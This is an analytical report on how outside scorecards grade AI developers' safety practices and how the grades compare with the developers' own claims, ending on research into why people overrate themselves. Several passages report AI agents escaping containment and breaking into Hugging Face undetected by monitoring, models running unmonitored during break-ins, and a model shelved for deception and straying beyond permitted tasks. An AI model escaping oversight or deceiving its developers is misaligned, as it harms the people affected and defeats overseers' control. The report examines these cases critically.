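Companies scored lowest on existential safety, where the best grade was D+. (The report's summary gives the highest grade as C-, but no company has that grade in the table.) The reviewers found that even the three leaders had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored above the rest because of their research and support for outside researchers. One reviewer objected to relying on interpretability, the attempt to read a model's inner workings, arguing that "detection is not prevention".

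The top three companies all received a C+ in risk assessment, and they have similar weaknesses. None had run human uplift trials, which compare how well people carry out a dangerous task with and without a model's help, on the models the institute looked at. Almost none had an independent review of its own safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed the timing of its outside testing relative to its internal use of a model. It reported that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the reviewers criticised the delay. The other companies may have done the same or worse, but they had not disclosed their timing, so the reviewers could not criticise it.

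Several grades reflect a gap between policy and conduct. The reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of it. They also accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or dropping promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to danger thresholds. The institute concluded that reassuring public messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and SpaceXAI diverged from the companies' commercial and political actions. For example, OpenAI opposed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

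The index shows large changes between editions more reliably than small ones. Anthropic's score hardly changed from the 2.67 it received in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while SpaceXAI fell from fourth to seventh. But the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators, one on serious incidents and one on military work. Both indicators are in the current harms domain, where SpaceXAI failed after reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children. Part of SpaceXAI's fall may therefore be due to the new indicators.

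### Grading the promises in safety frameworks

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assesses only what each company has committed to in writing. It covers the frameworks that twelve companies had published after promising to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. It excludes system cards and research papers, partly because a paper may describe something a company did once, while a framework is a continuing commitment.

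The researchers drew up 65 criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. One is whether a company states the most risk it will accept from each danger, such as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for decent detail with important gaps, and 75%, 90% or 100% for increasingly complete answers. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). One researcher scored three of the four areas (identifying, analysing and treating risks), a second scored governance, and two others checked every score for consistency. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, with the passages that supported them.

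Each area counts for a quarter of the overall score. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, a technology company from Abu Dhabi, scored 24% and Meta scored 21%. Eight of the twelve developers scored 20% or less: Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), SpaceXAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%).

SaferAI's benchmark is deliberately demanding, and a young industry could be expected to fall short of standards that airlines and nuclear plants developed over decades. So the researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing answer to every criterion. For example, if one firm scores 75% and 25% on two equally important criteria, and another scores 25% and 75%, each averages 50%, but a firm that copied the better answer on both would score 75%. A company that copied the best answers among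 the twelve actual companies on all 65 criteria would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

The 54% figure weakens the excuse that nobody yet knows what to write, because at least one company has already written each of the answers behind it. The excuse is weakest for governance, where a firm that copied its peers' best answers would score 75%, against a median of 20%. It is stronger for risk analysis, where the same firm would score only 39% and some of the methods may not exist yet. The 54% figure also depends on one company being able to adopt all these commitments together, and SaferAI did not test whether cost or competitive pressure would prevent that.

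Companies could close some of the gaps without new science. At least half of the companies scored zero for appointing an executive responsible for risk, while Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and almost all scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet listed.

The researchers read only the frameworks, so a perfect score would mean an exemplary written commitment. People can easily mistake these percentages for measurements of safety. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described 100% on SaferAI's scale as meaning that a company had implemented its safeguards in exemplary fashion, and the scale does use the word "implementation".

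The paper's scores are also out of date. It graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. The new text has a section on external review of the company's risk reports, which might raise its score under SaferAI's criteria. However, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers fault version 3 for replacing a promise to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Google DeepMind and Meta also revised their frameworks in April 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026, so an evaluator checking a current claim should start with those rather than the paper's 34%.

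### Research output and transparency

AI Lab Watch (2025) scored seven companies in seven categories, using fixed weights. Risk assessment counted for 27% of the total and preventing scheming (a model secretly working against its developer) for 21%. Contributions to safety research counted for 14%, preventing misuse and preparing for extreme security for 12% each, sharing information about risks for 8%, and planning for 6%. In July 2025, Anthropic had the highest overall score at 27%, followed by Google DeepMind with 21% and OpenAI with 17%. Meta had 5%, Microsoft and SpaceXAI 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. No company scored above 8% on scheming or above 5% on extreme security. The site was last updated in September 2025, so its scores don't cover how companies have handled the much stronger models of 2026.

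*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), from the Stanford-based group, measures how much companies disclose. It scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators covering the data and computing power used to build a model, the model itself, and its use after release. The average was about 41 points. IBM scored highest with 95, while SpaceXAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that these large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a very high one.

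Transparency overlaps with safety, since outsiders cannot check tests they never hear about. But companies also earn credit on the index for disclosing facts that have little to do with danger, such as the languages in a model's training data, so leading the index does not show that a company leads on safety.

### Why Meta ties with Google DeepMind in one ranking and trails far behind in another

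SaferAI scores Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Its paper notes that AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. (The July 2025 page gives Google DeepMind 21%.) A one-point lead on a scale that depends on judgement is effectively a tie, so the question is why the companies are level on one scorecard and far apart on the other.

Meta's framework describes in more detail than Google DeepMind's how a model might lead to disaster and how the company will monitor models after release. Google DeepMind scored higher on treating risks but lost marks for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch gave most weight to other things, and about 70% of the gap between the two companies on its scorecard comes from risk assessment and safety research. Google DeepMind scored 29% on risk assessment and 56% on safety research, compared with 1% and 28% for Meta. Both scorecards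 could be right about Meta, because a company can write a clear policy while publishing few tests and little research.

Both are also out of date. Meta's new leadership has published a fuller framework and carried out more tests. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Meta a D+ for risk assessment, still below Google DeepMind's C+. They also rated Google DeepMind's framework slightly higher, with a C to Meta's C-, even though they used SaferAI's own outline.

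DeepSeek's position varies even more. It failed the institute's index, but Wan and colleagues placed it in the same middle group as Anthropic and OpenAI. About a third of their indicators concern how a company built its model, and developers that release open models tend to disclose more about this. The institute gives far more weight than they do to whether a company has a plan for catastrophic risk.

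Anthropic ranks first more consistently. It leads in the institute's index, SaferAI's paper and AI Lab Watch, and Wan and colleagues found that it disclosed nearly everything OpenAI did and more. But these three first places are weaker evidence than three independent ratings would be, because the institute used SaferAI's evidence on frameworks and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research, and all the raters read many of the same company documents. If Anthropic's documents are better than its conduct, all the raters could overrate it.

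### When better reporting raises the score

The most common objection to scorecards is that they grade what a company publishes. The institute concedes that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. It has no indicator for how much a company spends on protecting its models from theft, because companies rarely disclose the figure. SaferAI likewise accepts that it may underrate a careful company that writes little and overrate a careless one that writes well.

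Reporting alone can raise a company's score on the transparency index considerably. In 2023, the researchers graded ten companies on public information and let them rebut the results before publication. The average was 37 points. For the next edition, seven months later, they asked companies to submit their own reports, and the average rose to 58. On average, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. For three smaller developers, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new disclosures supplied about half of all their points. Some disclosures were minor, such as that a company had not used paid workers to create training data. Few companies could have changed their practices so much in seven months, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of the rise to the reports.

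In 2025 the average dropped to about 41. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The researchers had rewritten the indicators, so these drops reflect both real changes at the companies and changes to the test. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but withheld them in 2025.

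Submitting a report seems to help a company's transparency score, but a company that already publishes a lot can evidently do well without submitting one. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports that year, including the three top scorers, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six. Anthropic was among those six, but it earned credit on all but two of the indicators where OpenAI did.

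SaferAI defends its reliance on documents by arguing that it chose practices that companies ought to write down. On that view, a framework that omits them is inadequate whatever the company does internally. This is a good reason to give the framework a low score, but it does not justify inferring that the company's private safeguards are equally weak. A developer that disputes that inference could settle the matter by showing its evidence to an auditor.

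Chinese companies are harder to grade because they make fewer voluntary promises, perhaps because their government sets more binding rules. The institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law so they don't mistake a different system for negligence. The summary may help them grade current practice, but it lists no binding national rules on the extreme risks that the index emphasises. One reviewer described deferring to the government on those risks as "complete passivity".

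### Answers nobody can check

The institute admits that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Its grades therefore depend partly on self-reporting, even though outsiders assign them. Errors in these reports probably raise grades more often than they lower them, since a company has little reason to invent a failure. This makes the survey an unlikely explanation when a developer rates itself above its grade.

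SaferAI notes that SpaceXAI's framework promised to share the results of safety tests, but the company released Grok 4 without a system card. Someone who graded only the framework would have given credit for the promise. The institute reduces this problem by including news reports, lawsuits and whistleblowers' accounts in its evidence. These sources cover only failures that become public, and reporters probably watch a famous American company more closely than a small or foreign one.

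Legal penalties could make written promises more reliable. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. But the fines also give a company's lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of "will", which would lower the company's SaferAI score.

### How much depends on the reviewers

Two competent reviewers could weigh the institute's evidence differently. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, a reader cannot tell whether a C for governance means that every reviewer chose C or that the panel split between A and F. SaferAI's method leaves less to judgment, but its researchers concede that reasonable people could disagree about whether an answer deserves 25% or 50%. SaferAI publishes all 780 explanations, so a company can dispute a particular score and show which sentence the researchers misread.

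The institute defends discretion by arguing that experts should be free to emphasise what they think matters most. Changing the domain weights would rarely reorder Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, because they appear in that order, or tie, in all six domains. To put OpenAI first, someone would have to give heavy weight to risk assessment, the one domain where it leads. The weights matter more lower in the ranking. Z.ai beats Meta on current harms, both fail existential safety, and Meta leads in the other four domains, so a reader who cares mainly about present-day harm would reverse their order.

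This test cannot detect a bias that runs through every domain. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and several reviewers share its concerns. Among them, Sneha Revanur founded and leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger founded and leads Evitable. On some indicators, companies earn credit for agreeing with a political position. One such indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A developer could reject that statement and still test its models carefully.

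The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. If the reviewers share a fear of AI, that would tend to lower every company's grade more than it would change the order. Their views are therefore a better reason to doubt that Anthropic deserves only a C+ than to doubt that it ranks first. Distortion is more likely for companies such as Mistral, whose leaders play down catastrophic risk and lose marks for doing so.

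The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, has an interest in showing that the index works. He told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, and pointed out that more than half had taken part. Participation was higher than in the early editions but slightly lower than in the previous one, when five of eight companies answered, according to Fortune (2025).

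SaferAI has a more specific conflict, because it helped G42 write the framework that it then ranked third. The paper discloses this, and readers can check the reasoning behind G42's scores. Leaving G42 out would not change the order of the other eleven companies or the median of 18%, though it might lower the 54% if G42 supplied some of the best answers. G42 may have scored higher partly because people who knew the criteria helped write its framework. Such help improves the document if the criteria are sound, but an evaluator should still discount G42's lead over Meta. The transparency index had a smaller conflict, because Kevin Klyman, who worked on it, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finalised its scores by then, and a colleague reviewed his work.

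### Mistral's complaint about open models

Mistral objects that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, whose internal settings anyone can download and change. It told Axios that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that independent people can scrutinise open models. It argued that having a few companies decide in private what is safe for everybody would also be dangerous.

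The complaint has some basis. One indicator asks whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, and a developer gives up most of that control when it publishes the weights. Safety tests also measure a model as its developer ships it, without protections that a bank or hospital later adds. But if every indicator within a domain counted equally, the one on further training would make up only about 2% of the overall score. Openness can also earn marks, because the index credits companies that give outside researchers access to their models.

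Most of Mistral's low marks have causes unrelated to its release of model weights. It had published neither a safety framework nor a whistleblowing policy, it did not answer the survey, and the reviewers found little to grade in its risk assessment. Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments, which include publishing a framework. Alibaba Cloud also releases open models, but it received a C- for current harms, where Mistral failed.

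Scorecards do not uniformly favour closed models either. Wan and colleagues found that companies with open flagship models were on average more transparent than the others. They put Mistral in their bottom group, but they had graded Mistral Medium 3, which they did not count as open. Tests of the models themselves give Mistral less support. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst when they acted as autonomous agents.

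## Comparing a developer's self-rating with the outside record

When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it claimed that the model showed "more aligned behavior than models from other developers". To check this against a scorecard, an evaluator first has to establish what the claim covers. It is about how the model behaved in June 2026 compared with every other developer's models, and it is only about rank, since Anthropic named no standard that the model had met.

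In the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, the closest counterpart to Anthropic's self-rating is the current harms domain, which covers results rather than plans. The reviewers gave Anthropic the highest grade there, a B-, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. This matches Anthropic's claim to be first.

The match is rough, though. Only four of the domain's nine indicators are test results for model behaviour. The others cover matters such as watermarks, privacy and military work, and the reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so the grade mostly describes earlier Claude models. The grade is consistent with Anthropic's claim but not a test of Mythos 5.

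People often extend claims like this one to the whole company. The index does rank Anthropic as the safest of the nine companies overall, with a score of 2.66. But that score is a C+, 0.38 points above OpenAI's and 1.34 points below an A, so the index doesn't support the conclusion that Anthropic's practices are good.

An evaluator should therefore record rank and level separately. Here the rank is correct and the level is C+. Anthropic did not say what grade it deserved, so the evaluator cannot calculate a difference in level. If Anthropic had given itself a B+ (3.3), it would have overestimated its level by 0.64 points while still ranking itself correctly.

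A developer's rank and grade can also change independently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic and OpenAI each a B for risk assessment. Seven months later each received a C+, but they were still the top two, so a record of ranks alone would have missed the drop. Part of the drop may be due to changes in the panel, since two of the eight winter reviewers had left and a new one had joined.

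### Claims that the rank does not support

The outside record gives less support to Anthropic's early 2026 claim that it had run "the most comprehensive set of safety evaluations of any model" on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ in the matching domain, risk assessment, but the Future of Life Institute put OpenAI ahead because it ran a broader set of tests and used a wider range of outside testers. Two reviewers singled out OpenAI for covering the most risks. Another praised Anthropic for testing whether models scheme and whether they can do AI research unaided.

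Anthropic therefore claimed first place but came second at best. OpenAI's lead is less than 0.4 points, because every C+ lies between 2.3 and 2.7. Anthropic's claim is better described as unsupported than false, because it could have been true when Anthropic made it. OpenAI had several months to catch up before the institute stopped collecting evidence, and "comprehensive" might refer to the number of tests rather than the range of dangers.

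OpenAI would also have trouble repeating its 2024 claim that its models were "industry-leading" on safety. The claim isn't about any particular part of safety, so the overall grade is the closest available measure of it, and OpenAI came second in both the winter and summer editions. Anthropic is ahead of it in five of the six domains, though a generous reader might still count the second of nine companies among the leaders.

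### Whether another scorecard would give the same answer

A company's rank might depend on who did the grading. One way to check is to compare two scorecards from about the same time. The Winter 2025 index and SaferAI's December 2025 ratings have five companies in common. The table shows how each company ranks among those five on each scorecard, and the square of the difference between its two ranks.

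| Company | Index score | Index rank | SaferAI score | SaferAI rank | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 1 | 34% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2 | 33% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 3 | 20% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| SpaceXAI | 1.17 | 4 | 16% | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 5 | 21% | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation turns these differences into one number. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, -1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The formula is 1 - 6S/(n(n² - 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences and n is the number of companies. Here S is 6 and n is 5, so the correlation is 1 - 36/120, or 0.7.

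This apparently strong agreement is weak evidence because it covers only five companies. There are 120 ways to rank five companies, and 14 of them would match the index at least this well. A scorecard with a random ranking would therefore match it at least this well about 12% of the time.

The correlation is also sensitive to small differences in scores. SaferAI put Meta one percentage point above Google DeepMind. If their order were reversed, the correlation would be 0.9. The Future of Life Institute put SpaceXAI only 0.07 points above Meta, and if that order were also reversed, the two rankings would be identical.

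The two scorecards also measure different things, since SaferAI grades only safety frameworks. A fairer comparison uses the index's own framework grades. In the winter edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, while SpaceXAI and Meta each received a D+. If tied companies share the average of their ranks, the correlation falls to 0.58. Grading the same thing should not make two groups agree less, so the correlation probably falls because letter grades hide the differences between tied companies. Agreement on frameworks would not be independent confirmation anyway, because the institute follows SaferAI's outline when it grades them.

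Anthropic ranks first and OpenAI second on both scorecards, so the claim that Anthropic leads these five developers doesn't depend on which scorecard an evaluator uses. The size of the lead does, since it is substantial in the index but only one percentage point in SaferAI's ratings. Meta's rank also differs between the two, so an evaluator should report both results.

### Promises to the White House

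Another approach is to compare what a company promised with what it did. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had brought in outsiders to attack its models. A company earned a point only if the researchers found enough evidence in documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024.

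OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points (83%), Anthropic 24, Google 23 and Microsoft 22. Amazon and Meta earned 20 each. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

This scorecard is the closest in date to OpenAI's 2024 claim, and OpenAI ranks first on it, but only one point ahead of Anthropic. Two researchers scored every company independently and at first disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, or about seven per company. The team then settled each disagreement by discussion. If it had settled one or two differently, Anthropic might have come first.

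Companies may have kept more of their promises than the 53% average suggests, because apart from the commitment on public reporting, they had not promised to publish anything about how they kept them. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Some may protect their weights well but say nothing, since a detailed description could help an attacker. Others mostly build products on other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect.

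High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and audio, their best result on any commitment, but half of them received full marks because they made no models that produce images or audio. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

Wang and colleagues therefore provide better evidence of how companies rank against each other than of how well each one performed, and the ranking is clearest where the differences are large. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, scored above the other ten companies, but the study can't show which of the top few kept its word best.

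### Promises to pause

A company's own policies are clearer evidence, because anyone can compare an old version with a new one. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all described conditions under which they would halt development. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judge that all four have since weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally.

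Anthropic's change is the best documented. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set capability levels and the protections each required, and committed the company to pause development if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, moved the company's commitments about competitors into an appendix. The reviewers described the new commitment as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. The appendix was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) in July.

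The company gave its reasons publicly. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the field's pace and "responsible developers" could no longer do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new version also added regular risk reports and a procedure for outsiders to review them, and Anthropic (2026) presented it as an improvement in transparency and accountability.

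The argument for the change has some force, because a pause by one careful company might achieve little if its rivals took its customers and researchers. But the argument works only if the company is more careful than the rivals that would overtake it. A developer that overplaces itself will find the argument convincing when it shouldn't. If every developer counts itself among the responsible ones, each has the same reason to continue, and none stops. So a company that misjudges its rank can accept more danger, even if it judges its own safeguards accurately.

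OpenAI's updated framework is based on similar reasoning. It lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's findings don't include reasons for the changes at Google DeepMind and Meta. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and that Meta had backtracked on its own commitments.

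In SaferAI's ratings, Meta's promise to stop development scored 75%, the highest of twelve companies. Anthropic's scored 50%, OpenAI's 25% and Google DeepMind's 10%. Meta has since weakened its promise, so an evaluator who relied on those ratings in late 2026 would credit it with a stronger promise than it now makes.

In 2026, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they would support a slowdown or a pause, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time and on terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first. These statements show that the leaders take the danger seriously, but not that any of the three companies is more willing than its rivals to accept the losses that stopping would bring.

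### Models in use inside the companies

Most public claims about safety describe a model that customers can use, but the same company may run other versions internally with fewer protections. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported on a September briefing by Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI. Chan told reporters that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that companies had not put internal safeguards in place. He added that the tests companies publish before a release may not represent how those companies have used the model.

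Chan did not tie missing safeguards to a specific incident, but admissions by both leading companies support him. OpenAI said it intentionally left safeguards off during a test in which its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its own report showed that its monitoring failed to flag the agents' activity. Anthropic said that during the three break-ins it reported in July, its models ran without the monitoring and filters of the public versions.

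A developer sometimes has good reason to turn off a model's safeguards, because finding out the worst the model can do requires testing a version that doesn't refuse. The institute's reviewers count such tests as good practice. But a model without safeguards needs stronger containment and closer monitoring than the public version, and in these cases it had too little of both. The admissions therefore show a failure of security and oversight, which a "best-aligned" claim does not cover.

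Days before the article appeared, Chan and Manning had published a paper with co-authors who included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes it less likely that they are hostile to the companies or misunderstand how they work. But they do not report how often companies run models this way, or whether some do it less than others, so their account is evidence about the general level of safety practices and can't be used to rank the companies.

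### Decisions that cost the companies something

Some conduct suggests more caution than the written policies require. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was permitted to do. Gioino notes that OpenAI also paused training twice in three months, the second time after its agents escaped again.

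On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve.

These decisions are better evidence of care than a boast, because a company gives up revenue or time when it holds a model back. OpenAI's decision shows that its internal tests can stop a release, which outsiders could not have known from its framework alone. Anthropic's delay did not depend on its rivals doing the same. This went beyond its policy, which no longer promises a unilateral pause.

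But the delays were modest. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The companies also chose what to announce, so a smaller or more secretive developer that quietly cancelled a model after a bad test would get no credit.

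A developer that gives up revenue over safety concerns may still not know how its model is used, and then it cannot accurately rate the safety of that use. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Later, when reporters asked about a strike on a school in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. He maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

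### How the comparison goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to compare a narrow claim with a broad grade. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba Cloud's models did better than expected on safety tests, but the company's overall grade is a D-, partly because it has published no safety framework. If Alibaba Cloud claimed that its models score well on safety tests, an evaluator who compared that claim with the D- would wrongly conclude that the company had overrated itself. A good overall grade can also hide a false claim about one practice, as Anthropic's first place might have hidden the weakness of its claim about testing.

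Publication dates can also mislead an evaluator. The Future of Life Institute published its Winter 2025 index in December, shortly after Anthropic called Opus 4.5 "likely the best-aligned frontier model" in late November 2025. But the institute had stopped collecting evidence on November 8, and it lists Opus 4.5 among the releases it missed. By the next edition, Anthropic had newer models. Neither edition tested the claim while it was current, so the record should list it as untested.

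Missing evidence is harder to handle, and even the institute's reviewers interpreted it differently. Some found little to grade on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. Neither observation shows how the companies treat employees who raise concerns. An evaluator who counts missing evidence as bad practice will conclude that secretive companies overrate themselves, whether or not they do. It is better to give a range, with one score that counts every unanswered question as a failure and another that leaves those questions out.

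The opposite error favours companies that publish a lot. Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations. They also noted that the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting the sexual exploitation of children there. They credited any documented step towards a commitment, even if the company was also doing something that worked against it. A company with good documents and poor practices could therefore overrate itself badly and still receive a similar score from outside reviewers.

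## Why people and organisations overrate themselves

A developer's staff may sincerely believe safety claims that go further than outside evidence supports. Psychologists have studied sincere overrating for decades, mostly in students, drivers and online survey respondents. They have several explanations, which lead to different predictions about an AI company.

### How strongly people favour themselves

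The broadest evidence comes from *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019), which reviews 124 published articles. Across 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants, people rated themselves above their average peer by 0.78 standard deviations. Five unusually large samples supplied about 95% of the participants, but the other 286, with about 45,000 people, also give 0.78.

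The standard deviation measures how much people's answers differ from one another. For example, in one part of a survey of American drivers, *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* (Koppel, Andersson and colleagues, 2023), 387 people compared the safety of their driving with that of others in their state, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant average. Their mean answer was 5.50, which is 1.50 above average, and the standard deviation was 1.08, so the effect was 1.50 divided by 1.08, or 1.39.

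If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.78 means that about 78% of people rate themselves above the midpoint. The effect doesn't show how far above average they think they are. If nearly everyone chose a point just above the midpoint, the answers would hardly vary and the effect would be very large, though each person would be claiming only a slight advantage.

Researchers measure the effect in four main ways. The last column of the table gives the estimate under the harshest assumption Zell and colleagues tried, that journals strongly preferred studies that found the effect.

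| Method | What participants do | Effect | Harshest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Say whether they are above or below average | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Direct | Compare themselves with the average person on one scale | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Indirect | Rate themselves and the average person on separate scales | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Percentile | Estimate what percentage of people they equal or beat | 0.62 | 0.21 |

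The direct method probably gives high figures because the question makes people think more about their own qualities than about other people's. A developer that calls itself "industry-leading" is making much the same comparison. Results from the percentile method are the hardest to dismiss, since it compares people with the median rather than the mean. Koppel and colleagues also used percentile scales, and more than 90% of the people who answered on them thought they drove more safely than the median driver.

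The percentile estimate would also shrink the most if journals had published selectively. Zell and colleagues found little sign that they had, and even under the harshest assumption the overall effect was still 0.50. They also point to experiments in which people who thought they were above average were willing to bet money on it, so most people probably believe their own ratings.

The effect is larger for personality traits (0.89) than for abilities (0.51), and on the harshest assumption the figure for abilities falls to 0.09. The difficulty of the ability matters even more. In seven samples that covered both easy and hard abilities, people rated themselves well above average on the easy ones (1.10) and below average on the hard ones (-0.52). The effect also declines with age, from a predicted 0.88 at age 20 to 0.44 at age 70. It is almost exactly the same size in college students as in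 other people, so the large share of student samples is little reason to dismiss the evidence.

In 11 samples that included both groups, the effect was 0.98 for participants from Western countries such as the United States and 0.40 for East Asians. But only three of these samples allowed a comparison by type of trait, and in those three the gap disappeared for qualities such as loyalty and cooperation. These results don't justify predicting that Chinese developers are more modest about safety, particularly if they think of safety as a duty to society.

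If companies behaved like the people in these studies, a developer would be most likely to overrate itself relative to its peers on qualities that resemble character, such as being responsible or caring about the risks. It would be less confident about hard technical tasks, such as protecting a model from theft by a foreign government. The public claims recorded earlier don't test this, because they are mostly about how models behave.

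### How well self-ratings match measured ability

A second body of research compares people's ratings of their abilities with test scores, grades and supervisors' judgements. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 reviews of this research and found an average correlation of .29, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. If both measures follow bell curves, this correlation means that someone who rates themselves higher than most people do has about a 59% chance of also performing better than most, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

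The correlation doesn't measure whether people rate themselves too high. If everyone added 20 points to their true test score, the correlation would be perfect and everyone would have overestimated. The correlation also understates how well people know themselves, because some of the outside measures are poor. For example, when an employee and a supervisor disagree, the supervisor may be wrong.

People judge some of their abilities much more accurately than others. The correlation between self-ratings and performance was .63 for language skills and .09 for nonverbal skills, and it ranged from .19 to .36 in six reviews of performance at work. Language skills may be easier to judge because learners find out every day whether other people understand them. Zell and Krizan found that people judged themselves more accurately when the question was specific and when the task was familiar, simple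 and objectively scored.

Rating a developer's overall safety has none of these advantages. "Safety" is broad, each new model is partly unfamiliar, the work is complex, and the graders rely on judgement. If what holds for people also holds for companies, this suggests that developers' self-ratings would be a poor guide to their practices. There are too few developers to measure the correlation well. With the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, a measured correlation of .29 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about -.46 to .80.

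### Vague standards

People can rate themselves highly without getting any fact wrong if they are free to decide what the quality means. David Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg tested this explanation in 1989 by asking students to compare themselves with others at their university on a list of traits. The more kinds of behaviour a trait could describe, the more favourably the students compared themselves with their peers. "Neat", for example, leaves less room for interpretation than "sensitive", which could refer to kindness, artistic taste or many other things.

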